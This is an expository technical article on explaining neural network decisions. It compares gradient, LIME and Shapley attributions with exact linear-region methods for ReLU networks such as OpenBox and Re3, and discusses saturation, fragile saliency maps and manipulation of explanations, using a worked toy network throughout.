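# Exact and approximate explanations of neural network decisions: local attributions, linear regions and path-based methods

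## What attributions claim and what "exact" can mean

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a model a score meant to show how much that feature contributed to a particular output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the entries on a loan application. Researchers developed attribution methods for neural networks because a trained network's behavior comes from a great many unlabeled numerical weights, which nobody can interpret by reading them directly. Dozens of methods now exist, and they often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

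Attribution methods differ in what they explain. Most popular ones start from a gradient or a fitted linear model, which may describe the network only very near the input. Others work from the network's structure, and their results are often called exact. "Exact" can mean several things, and a method can be exact in one sense but not in the others.

### A small network and its output

A feedforward neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the numbers it receives plus a constant. In a ReLU network the hidden units (those between input and output) then output max(0, z), written ReLU(z), so a unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. In the notation of Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, a network with N hidden layers is

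h⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾

h⁽ⁿ⁾ = W⁽ⁿ⁾ ReLU(h⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) + b⁽ⁿ⁾, for n = 2, …, N

f(x) = W⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ ReLU(h⁽ᴺ⁾) + b⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾

where each W holds a layer's weights and each b its constants. Once it is known which units are on, every max drops out and a linear formula plus a constant remains. The inputs that share one on/off record form a linear region.

Lim and colleagues also give a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs and three hidden units, here named A, B and C:

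A = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)

C = ReLU(A − B + 2)

y = C − 1

The network computes y = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 2) − 1, and the class is "positive" if y > 0. At the input (1, 4), the first layer gives A = ReLU(3) = 3 and B = ReLU(1) = 1, and the second layer gives C = ReLU(3 − 1 + 2) = 4. All three units are on, and y = 3, so the class is positive.

The number 3 is a score and "positive" is a decision, which would have been the same with a score of 0.01. With more than two classes, a network usually has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. Most attribution methods explain a score, so one must choose which score to explain. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images typical of a class using the raw class score, not the softmax probability, which rescales the scores of all classes to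 sum to one. A softmax probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall.

The choice can change the attributions a good deal. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) consider two inputs whose sum goes through a sigmoid, a curve that flattens out at 1. They measure contributions from a baseline of zeros, where the sigmoid gives 0.5. If one input is 100 and the other 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25. Measured before the sigmoid, an input of 100 contributes 100 in both cases.

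### The familiar methods

The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the score changes as feature i moves and the other features stay put. Backpropagation, a single backward pass through the network, computes all of them at once. Together they give the tangent approximation

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

for small changes δ. How small the changes must be is the whole difficulty, and the gradient alone does not settle it.

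Saliency uses the gradient itself as the attribution. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute value, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, and for color images the largest value across a pixel's color channels. They justified it as a first-order approximation near the image. A high value marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. The absolute value hides whether a feature pushed the score up or down, so *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) left saliency maps out of its comparison. Other authors keep the sign and use the same name.

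Input times gradient gives feature i the score xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues read it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Multiplying by the input changes what the score measures, so the gradient and input times gradient can rank features differently and both be correct. Ancona and colleagues use the example of two investments, with capital after ten years of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, input times gradient gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital came from the first.

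LIME treats the network as a black box and fits a simple model to its outputs around the input, known as a surrogate model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input by a string of ones and zeros z′ that records which words or image patches are present. They switch off random subsets, run the network on each altered input z, and fit a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ by minimizing

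Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The weight πₓ makes samples close to x count for more. Here D is a distance and σ is a width that the user picks. The penalty Ω allows at most K nonzero weights, to keep the result readable. The fitted weights w are the attribution. In this setting, f is usually a class probability.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For attribution the players are the d features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". A common way to make a feature absent is to give it its value in a baseline x′, a reference input such as all zeros. The score of feature i is then

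φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In the formula, φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all orders in which the features can be switched one at a time. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature switches, whichever feature that is, so each feature averages ½. With the baseline (1, 0), x₂ receives 1 and x₁ receives 0.

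### Four claims under one word

The weakest claim is that some simple formula g matches f at one input x, so that g(x) = f(x). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this local accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes this type of claim for a much larger system. It replaces every nonlinear step of a language model with a linear stand-in, chosen so that the altered model stays faithful on one specific input. A match at one point has some value, but it is easy to achieve. For the small network above, even the formula "y is always 3" matches perfectly at (1, 4).

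A match throughout a region means that g(x) = f(x) for every x in a stated set, the validity region. Dethise and Canini use "exact" in this sense in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*. They break a network into linear formulas and give the set of inputs on which each one holds, up to a solver precision of 10⁻⁸. The formula "y is always 3" fails this test if the region includes any point where y is not 3. A formula that passes shows only how the score responds to changes inside the region. Dividing the score among the features is a further step that requires something to compare against.

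Completeness supplies the comparison. It requires the attributions to add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness is also called efficiency or summation to delta. Dethise and Canini use "complete" differently, to mean that their formulas cover every point of the region under analysis. In the small network, the baseline (0, 0) gives y = 1, so a complete attribution at (1, 4) must add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (50, −48) all qualify. Because completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided between the inputs, its defenders always add further axioms.

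One score per feature cannot record how features interact. Ancona and colleagues require more than a correct total. For any group of features, the scores should add up to the drop in output when zeros replace that group. They prove that the five methods they study, including input times gradient, meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. In the x₁x₂ example, each feature has a score of ½, yet setting either one to zero lowers the output by the full 1.

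The last claim is about the decision, not the score. It states conditions under which every input in a stated domain gets the same class. One such condition is that a set of features, called a sufficient reason, stays at its present values. The guarantee can hold even when the score varies widely. Conversely, a complete attribution may account for the whole score and still not show which changes would flip the class. Sarpong and Commey describe a weaker alternative, Anchors, which returns rules under which the prediction stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ. That may be good enough in practice when δ is small, but it does not guarantee the same class for every input.

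The table sets the familiar methods against these claims.

| Method | Matches at the input | Matches on a stated region | Adds up to f(x) − f(x′) | Guarantees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (signed gradient) | Only with a constant added | No region stated | Not in general | No |
| Input times gradient | Not in general | No region stated | In special cases, with a zero baseline | No |
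| LIME | Not in general | No | Not in general | No |
| Shapley value with a baseline | Yes, after adding f(x′) | No | Yes | No |

Saliency can be more exact than its entry suggests. Lim and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network the gradient is exactly the weight vector W of the linear formula that applies at x, and that input times gradient multiplies those weights by the input. The approximation Simonyan and colleagues offered is therefore exact throughout a linear region, provided someone works out the constant and the region's borders.

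It follows from the results of Ancona and colleagues that input times gradient scores add up in a ReLU network with no constants. Sarpong and Commey's statement that they add up only when the model is linear is therefore slightly too strict. The small network has constants in both layers and at the output, so its scores are not guaranteed to add up.

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only local fidelity for LIME, and they suggested measuring the fit on the samples and reporting it to the user. Lundberg and Lee later argued that LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy or consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of the other features.

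In "exact Shapley value", the word "exact" has another meaning, which is that the formula was computed in full, without sampling. This takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v in general and is seldom feasible beyond about 20 features. Only the arithmetic is exact, and how informative the result is depends on the choice of v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show how much this choice matters in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and 7 of its 10 features had no effect on its predictions. The baseline version of the Shapley value gave those seven features a score of zero, but a version that averages the output over training data resembling the patient gave them nonzero scores.

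The well-known uniqueness theorem for Shapley values does not justify the word "exact" either. Lundberg and Lee stated that only the Shapley value combines local accuracy, consistency and a zero score for missing features. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) gave a counterexample showing that the theorem also needs symmetry, meaning equal scores for features that contribute equally. Even with symmetry added, the theorem takes v as given.

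### Three kinds of path

"Path" is nearly as ambiguous as "exact". Ancona and colleagues use it in a single paper for both a line from a baseline to the input and a chain of connected units, which are largely unrelated.

An input path is a curve γ through input space with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, defined without reference to hidden units. It is usually the straight line γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). For the small network, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 4) consists of the points (α, 4α).

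A neuron path is a chain of connected hidden units, one per layer, from input to output. The small network has two, A–C and B–C. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over such paths, each contributing the product of its weights and its units' slopes. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when on and 0 when off, so only paths whose units are all on contribute to the sum. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) obtains its local linear weights this way. Lim and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any connected set of hidden units, and call the one-per-layer chain a "one-way complete path".

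A ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree that tests whether each unit is on. An input's decision path is the sequence of tests it goes through, with their results. At (1, 4) the tests are x₂ − x₁ > 0, then x₁ + x₂ − 4 > 0, then A − B + 2 > 0, and all three hold. The final test, y > 0, gives the class. TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley values for models already built from decision trees, has a "path-dependent" setting that refers to paths of this kind. This setting estimates the effect of a missing feature from how the training data divided at the tree's splits.

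## Where a gradient is exact: the linear regions of a ReLU network

An activation pattern records which ReLU units are on and which are off, and all inputs in a linear region share the same pattern. Given this pattern, matrix multiplication with the network's weights gives both the formula the network computes in the region and the region's borders.

### The formula inside a region

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write each layer's part of the pattern as a diagonal matrix D⁽ⁿ⁾, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For all inputs in the region, multiplying by this matrix has the same effect as the ReLU:

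ReLU(h⁽ⁿ⁾) = D⁽ⁿ⁾h⁽ⁿ⁾

With two hidden layers, putting this into the layer equations gives

f(x) = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾(W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾) + b⁽³⁾

Multiplying out the brackets leaves f(x) = Wx + b, where

W = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾

b = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾b⁽¹⁾ + W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾b⁽²⁾ + b⁽³⁾

Every further layer adds two matrices to the product and one term to the constant.

In the small network, W⁽¹⁾ has the rows (−1, 1) for unit A and (1, 1) for unit B, and b⁽¹⁾ is (0, −4). Unit C has weights W⁽²⁾ = (1, −1) and constant 2, and the output has weight 1 and constant −1. At (1, 4) all three units are on, so both D matrices drop out:

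W = (1, −1) · W⁽¹⁾ = (−1 − 1, 1 − 1) = (−2, 0)

b = (1, −1) · (0, −4) + 2 − 1 = 5

The formula is y = −2x₁ + 5, which gives 3 at (1, 4), as it should.

The gradient of Wx + b is W, so signed saliency gives the region's exact weights, as Lim and colleagues point out. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) states the same fact in terms of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the outputs' partial derivatives. Saliency does not give the constant b or the region's borders.

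The constant is easy to recover, since b = f(x) − Wx. It can also be large. At (1, 4), input times gradient gives (−2, 0), which sums to −2. The score is 3, so the constant is 5.

The region's borders matter more, because the weights are correct only for changes that stay inside them. Feature x₂ has a weight of exactly 0 because it raises A and B equally, and C subtracts one from the other. But x₂ = 4 also keeps A and B on, so setting x₂ to 0 turns both off and lowers the score from 3 to 1.

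All of this applies to the raw score. A softmax probability isn't piecewise linear, so even inside a region its gradient gives only a local linear approximation.

### How far the formula holds

In the first layer, every z is a linear function of the input. If those units are held on or off, every z in the second layer is also linear in the input, and so on for each later layer. Each hidden unit therefore contributes one linear inequality, z > 0 if it is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that may extend to infinity and contains the line segment between any two of its points. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that the number of inequalities grows only linearly with depth.

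For the small network with all units on, the inequalities are:

- x₂ > x₁, from unit A
- x₁ + x₂ > 4, from unit B
- x₁ < 3, from unit C, whose z is −2x₁ + 6 in this region

C's border depends on which of the units before it are on. Where A is off and B is on, C's z is 6 − x₁ − x₂, so the border is the line x₁ + x₂ = 6. This line meets the other part of the border at (3, 3), where the border bends. Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the same effect for a network with two inputs and six hidden units. Its two first-layer units cut a square into four parts, and its four second-layer units cut those parts into 11, 5, 5 and 1 pieces.

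A user may not want a list of inequalities, which can run to thousands of lines for a network of any size. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, reduce the list to one number, the distance from the input to the nearest border:

r(x) = min over hidden units of |z| / ‖∇z‖

Here ∇z is the gradient of the unit's z with respect to the input, and ‖∇z‖ is its length. Within the region z changes at a constant rate, fastest along its gradient, so the shortest trip to z = 0 has length |z| / ‖∇z‖. Lee and colleagues prove that the smallest of these distances is the radius of the largest ball around x inside the region. For the small network at (1, 4):

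| Unit | z inside the region | z at (1, 4) | ‖∇z‖ | Distance to border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₂ − x₁ | 3 | √2 | 2.12 |
| B | x₁ + x₂ − 4 | 1 | √2 | 0.71 |
| C | −2x₁ + 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The nearest border point is (0.5, 3.5), at a distance of 0.71, where B turns off. The formula y = −2x₁ + 5 therefore still holds after any change to the input shorter than 0.71, in any direction.

This is a worst-case figure. Raising x₂ from 4 to 1,000, for example, never leaves the region. For one particular change, running the network on the changed input and comparing the two activation patterns takes less computation and is less conservative. If the patterns match, the formula holds at every point between the two inputs, because the region is convex.

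The distance can also underestimate how far the formula holds, because two regions with different patterns may share a formula. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the typical cause, a layer whose units are all off. In the small network, C is off at (4, 5), so y = −1. The nearest border is A's, 0.71 away, but y is still −1 on the other side. The formula doesn't change until x₁ falls to 3, one unit away. Lee and colleagues call a maximal connected set with the same derivatives a "complete linear region", and their distance is a lower bound on the distance to its edge.

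One forward pass gives every z, but computing every ∇z by backpropagation takes a separate backward pass for each hidden unit. Lee and colleagues avoid this by freezing the pattern, which makes the network linear. They then run it on an all-zero input and, for each feature, on an input with a 1 for that feature and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the all-zero result from each of the others gives the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to that feature. For D features this takes D + 1 forward passes, which is manageable for a small image but requires a very large amount of computation for a photograph with 270,000 input values.

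A region's borders and weights are not enough to explain the decision. The inputs (1, 4) and (2.8, 4) lie in the same region and have the same gradient, but the second has a score of −0.6 and falls in the other class. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) add the class condition to the region's inequalities, then use linear programming to remove every inequality that the others imply. In the small network, a positive class requires −2x₁ + 5 > 0, or x₁ < 2.5. This makes x₁ < 3 redundant, so the explanation at (1, 4) is x₂ > x₁, x₁ + x₂ > 4 and x₁ < 2.5.

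Woods and colleagues call the result a minimally complete explanation. It is minimal as a description of this part of the region, but it can contain conditions that the decision doesn't need. For example, the point (0.5, 3) violates x₁ + x₂ > 4 but is still classified as positive, with a score of 3.5. The explanation includes this inequality because the formula changes at that line, not because the positive class requires it.

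### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses these facts in an explanation method called OpenBox. The method works with any activation function made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which has two. Chu and colleagues required explanations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs.

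The algorithm runs the network on each training input and finds the activation pattern. If the pattern is new, it computes W and b by the matrix products above and stores them with the region's inequalities. Otherwise, it moves on to the next input. The running time is proportional to the number of training inputs times the number of features.

OpenBox explains a prediction with two sets of weights. The first set, the rows of W, shows which features count for each class inside the region. The second set, the polytope boundary features, shows why the input is in that region. These are the coefficients of x in each border's inequality, after OpenBox has dropped the redundant inequalities. At (1, 4) in the small network they would include (1, 1) for unit B, so x₂ appears in the full explanation although its weight in W is zero.

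Chu and colleagues first tried the method on 20,000 synthetic points in the plane. The network had 22 hidden units, so there were 2²² conceivable patterns, about 4.2 million. The training points produced 266. Others may exist where there was no data, so the stored set is equivalent to the network only on the regions it contains. Chu and colleagues propose adding to the set whenever a new input falls outside those regions.

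The comparison of OpenBox with LIME used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing, with one network trained to separate ankle boots from bags and another to separate coats from pullovers. LIME was too slow to process all the test images within 24 hours, so the comparison used a sample of 600 per task. OpenBox's formulas reproduced the network's probabilities on every image. LIME's fitted models came fairly close on boots and bags but were far off on coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1.

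The perfect score is expected, because OpenBox recomputes the network's own arithmetic and any mismatch would have been a bug. LIME does not guarantee a match, and it fits a linear function directly to the probability, which is nonlinear. The result confirms that LIME's error can be large even on a very small network.

In a fairer comparison of OpenBox and LIME, Chu and colleagues set the highest-weighted pixels of each image to zero and measured how much the network's prediction changed. On both tasks, zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the average probability more than zeroing those chosen by LIME, and it changed more of the predicted labels. The gap was wider for boots and bags. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the predicted probabilities, which were nearly all close to 0 or 1 and so gave LIME little slope to fit.

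However, these networks were unusually well suited to a linear explanation. Each had only ten hidden units, and for the pixel experiment Chu and colleagues used versions trained with non-negative and sparse weights. In these versions, a single region contained more than 98% of the training images on each task, so the weights from one region were probably a good guide well beyond the immediate neighborhood of an image. In an ordinary network, zeroing several pixels could easily move an image across many region borders, and OpenBox's guarantee no longer applies once that happens.

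Exact weights were not always readable. On coats and pullovers, the unconstrained network's features were cluttered, while the non-negative and sparse version highlighted collars and shoulders much more clearly at almost the same test accuracy (0.867 against 0.868). The improvement came from training a different network, because an exact method can't make a given network's features clearer.

### Unwrapping and Re3

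Sudjianto and colleagues reached the same local formulas two years later and built diagnostic tools around them, with credit risk in home lending as their case study. Their "unwrapper" also covers only the activation patterns that occur in the training data. It treats each region's formula as a small regression model, and users can plot its coefficients, compare them with other regions' and check how many training cases each region contains. In large networks, many regions contain a single training case or cases of only one class, which Sudjianto and colleagues call a critical problem.

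A more recent version is ReLU Region Reasoning, or Re3, from *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026). It computes W and b for one input at a time, then reports each feature's contribution to the class score and to the probability. Barua, Ahmed and Begum present Re3 as a less computationally demanding alternative to OpenBox, which they wrongly describe as enumerating every region. OpenBox computes only the regions that its data visits, and its formula for a single input is the same as theirs. Re3 mainly adds statistics on regions, and tools for tracing individual units and testing what-if changes.

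Barua and colleagues describe the probability contributions as exact too. Re3 computes them by multiplying the score contributions by the derivatives of the softmax, which gives the correct rate of change at the input. But because the softmax is nonlinear, these contributions do not exactly predict how the probability responds to a change of any size, whereas the score contributions do so for the score.

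A more serious problem is that the what-if ranges can be too wide. Barua and colleagues measure how far each test input can move before its formula stops applying. On the Iris flower data, they report a median distance of 0.145 for a network with two hidden layers and 0.109 for one with three. But they calculate these distances by dividing |z| by the length of the unit's own weight vector, whereas Lee and colleagues divide by the length of the gradient of z with respect to the input. The two lengths are generally equal only in the first hidden layer. For unit C in the small network, Re3's formula gives 4/√2 = 2.83, although the border is 2 away. This error doesn't affect the range at (1, 4), because B's border is closer. In a network where a later unit has the nearest border, Re3's range could include changes that leave the region. The distances reported for the deeper networks are therefore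 not guarantees.

Barua and colleagues also tested stability by running each method with 50 random seeds on 15 test inputs from each of five datasets. Re3's feature rankings had a correlation of 1.000 between runs. The correlation ranged from 0.094 on spam emails to 0.732 on health survey data for LIME, and from 0.508 to 0.941 for SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimator of Shapley values. Re3's consistency is a practical advantage over sampling, because two people who explain the same decision should get the same answer. But any method without randomness, including plain saliency, would also score 1.000, and the test doesn't show whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

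### Consistency between similar inputs

Inside a region the gradient is constant, so every input there gets the same weights. Moving from (1, 4) past (0.5, 3.5) crosses into another region, which turns B off and changes the formula from y = −2x₁ + 5 to y = −x₁ + x₂ + 1. Both formulas give 4 at the border, so the score doesn't jump, but the gradient changes abruptly from (−2, 0) to (−1, 1). Two inputs a millionth apart on opposite sides of the border can therefore have different exact explanations, one in which x₂ has no effect and one in which it matters as much as x₁.

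The size of the jump follows from the continuity of the score. If only one unit switches, the two formulas agree wherever that unit's z is zero, so their difference must be a multiple of z:

W_new − W_old = c · ∇z

In the example, W_new − W_old = (1, 1), which is B's gradient multiplied by 1. In general, the size of c is the weight of the unit's output in the score. The difference does not depend on how close the two inputs are, so a unit with a strong influence on the score produces a big jump even when the step between them is small.

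OpenBox only partly meets its own definition of consistency. Chu and colleagues compared the weights for each sampled image with those for its nearest neighbor. The networks were small, with ten hidden units, and about half of the images had exactly the same weights as their neighbor because both were in the same region. Across all the images, neighbors' explanations were more alike with OpenBox than with LIME.

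In larger networks, inputs rarely share a region. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the 10,000 test images fell into 10,000 different regions. Barua and colleagues also found almost one region per image when they fed MNIST pixels directly to their networks. The guarantee that inputs in the same region get the same explanation still holds, but it applies to few or no pairs of test images. Stored regions also become less useful for new inputs. In Barua and colleagues' network with three hidden layers, trained on the spam data, 235 of the 507 regions reached by test emails had not occurred in training.

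The regions are small as well as numerous. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, the median distance from an input to the nearest border was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one gray level out of 256 moves the input about 0.004, more than six times that distance. The input may still stay in its region, because 0.0006 is the distance in the worst direction, but this distance doesn't guarantee that it will.

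Sudjianto and colleagues respond with an algorithm that merges connected regions whose formulas have similar coefficients, and attaches regions with a single case or a single class to a nearby region with more data. This gives fewer formulas, each based on more cases. However, merging changes the model, so the formulas are exact only for the merged model and not for the original network. A lender could reasonably prefer the simpler merged model, but would then need to use it to make lending decisions as well as to explain them.

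Lee and colleagues instead train the network to have larger regions from the start. Maximizing the distance directly is awkward, because only the nearest unit affects it and the ratio behaves badly in training. They add a smoother penalty to the usual training loss, summed over the hidden units:

‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)

The user picks the constant C. The first term penalizes units whose values change sharply with the input, and the second pushes each z to be at least 1 away from zero. The penalty resembles the one used for support vector machines, which are trained to find the dividing line with the most room on each side.

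On MNIST, the median distance rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.0297 when accuracy was allowed to fall to 97%. At 98% accuracy, the 10,000 test images still occupied 9,986 regions, so few images shared one. At 97%, they occupied 8,523, and some regions contained visually similar digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. Larger regions therefore made explanations agree more often, including for images of different classes.

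The gain was much smaller on photographs. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on Caltech-256, a set of images in 256 categories. Computing the distances would have required a cluster of processors, so they instead sampled points near each image and measured how much the gradient changed. The penalty reduced the median change by about 6%, and accuracy stayed roughly the same.

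## How local attributions mislead

An attribution can be wrong about what the network does, or it can be correct and still mislead a reader who wanted to know something else. The small network shows both problems at (1, 4), where the true slopes are (−2, 0). The gradient correctly gives 0 for x₂, but a reader who concludes that x₂ played no part is wrong, because setting x₂ to 0 lowers the score. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, gives (−1, 1), which is false as a statement about the slopes. Calculating the slopes correctly fixes this second problem, but the first requires a different comparison, such as the score before and after x₂ is set to 0.

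### Saturation and cancellation

With x₁ held at 1, the score of the small network depends on x₂ as follows:

- y = 1 for x₂ up to 1, where A and B are both off
- y = x₂ between 1 and 3, where A is on and B is off
- y = 3 from x₂ = 3 upward, where both are on

The input (1, 4) is on the upper flat stretch. All of x₂'s effect occurs between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the derivative at x₂ = 4 cannot reflect it. Researchers call this saturation. It happens here because x₂'s large effects through A and B cancel, giving the same gradient as if x₂ had no effect.

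Local attributions can miss even more when a unit is off. At (4, 5), C is off, the score is −1 and the gradient is (0, 0), so saliency and input times gradient both give every feature an attribution of 0. Yet setting x₁ to 0 would raise the score to 5 and setting x₂ to 0 would raise it to 1, and either change would flip the class.

Smooth functions saturate too. Sarpong and Commey use the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 from x = 0 to x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Any method that uses only the function's behavior close to the input will miss this rise.

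The remedy is to compare the input with a second point. Occlusion, the simplest way to do this, replaces one feature with a baseline value and records how far the score drops. At (1, 4) with a baseline of zeros, x₂ gets 3 − 1 = 2 and x₁ gets 3 − 5 = −2. Each number is correct for removing that feature alone, but they add up to 0, while the score at (1, 4) is 2 higher than at (0, 0). DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, keeps the backward pass but replaces derivatives with differences from a reference input. One can also average the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, which gives exactly 0.993 in the exponential example.

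The plain gradient is still the right tool for small changes. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading an attribution as how much the prediction changes when a feature rises by one unit, but the signed gradient can be read that way inside a linear region.

### Unstable gradients

A ReLU network's gradient can also be correct at one input but useless a short distance away, because it changes abruptly at the borders between linear regions. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, a typical input was very close to the nearest border.

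In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured how much small changes to a photograph alter its saliency map. They used 512 images that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labeled correctly. When they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels out of 256, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the image.

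Deliberate changes to the image altered the maps more. The attack takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changes the map. Among the resulting images that keep the same predicted label, it selects the one whose map changed most. On one photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

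The figure for random noise suggests more change than is visible in the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that the noise mainly changed small areas within a map and had little effect on its overall shape. The map is therefore more reliable for showing roughly which part of an image mattered than for showing which individual pixels did.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. The difference is still a serious problem for, say, a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, because two scans that look identical could lead to different choices.

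High dimension is part of the reason. Take a score g(w · x), where g is a smooth curve. A small change δ alters each feature's gradient by a proportion of roughly

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

If every feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a fixed length of w, that sum can grow as the square root of the number of features, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can have a large combined effect. In this one-unit model, all the gradients change in the same proportion, so the ranking of features stays the same. A deep network combines many units with different weights, so the ranking can change too.

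Depth can also make gradients vary erratically between nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained networks with one input variable and 200 ReLU units per layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values of that input. Nearby values had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the plot resembled white noise, in which neighboring values are unrelated.

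Balduzzi and colleagues explain why gradients at different inputs become less correlated with depth by counting the neuron paths whose units are all on, since only these contribute to the gradient. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for each of two inputs, and a quarter are on for both. Then only half of the units on for the first input are also on for the second, so each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. After L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls more slowly in residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its own input. With suitable rescaling it falls only as about 1/√L, and they predict a value of 0.7 for one 100-layer design.

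This analysis covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. Sarpong and Commey cite shattering as a known property of deep networks, which is a broader claim than the proof supports. For trained networks, direct measurements such as those by Ghorbani and colleagues or Lee and colleagues are better evidence.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can make the map match almost any picture. Their method looks for an altered image x̃ that minimizes

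‖h(x̃) − t‖² + γ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

where h is the map, t is the target map and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. Inside a linear region the gradient is constant, so the search has no slope to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore run it on a copy of the network with softplus units, which output log(1 + e^(βz))/β, a rounded version of the ReLU. They then test the altered image on the original network. They tried this on 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The new maps closely resembled their targets, every classification stayed the same, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

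The same paper derives an upper bound on how much a map can change between inputs that share the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface formed by these inputs, so its direction changes quickly where the surface curves sharply. For a softplus network whose gradient is bounded away from zero, the normalized map changes by at most β · C · d between two points on the surface, where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. As β grows, the softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, which is consistent with the sudden jumps at region borders.

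The formula also suggests a repair, which is to compute the map with a small β. The small network with β = 1 gives these gradients:

| Input | Original gradient | Softplus gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (−2, 0) | (−1.64, 0.22) |
| (0.5, 3.5), on B's border | jumps from (−2, 0) to (−1, 1) | (−1.43, 0.45) |

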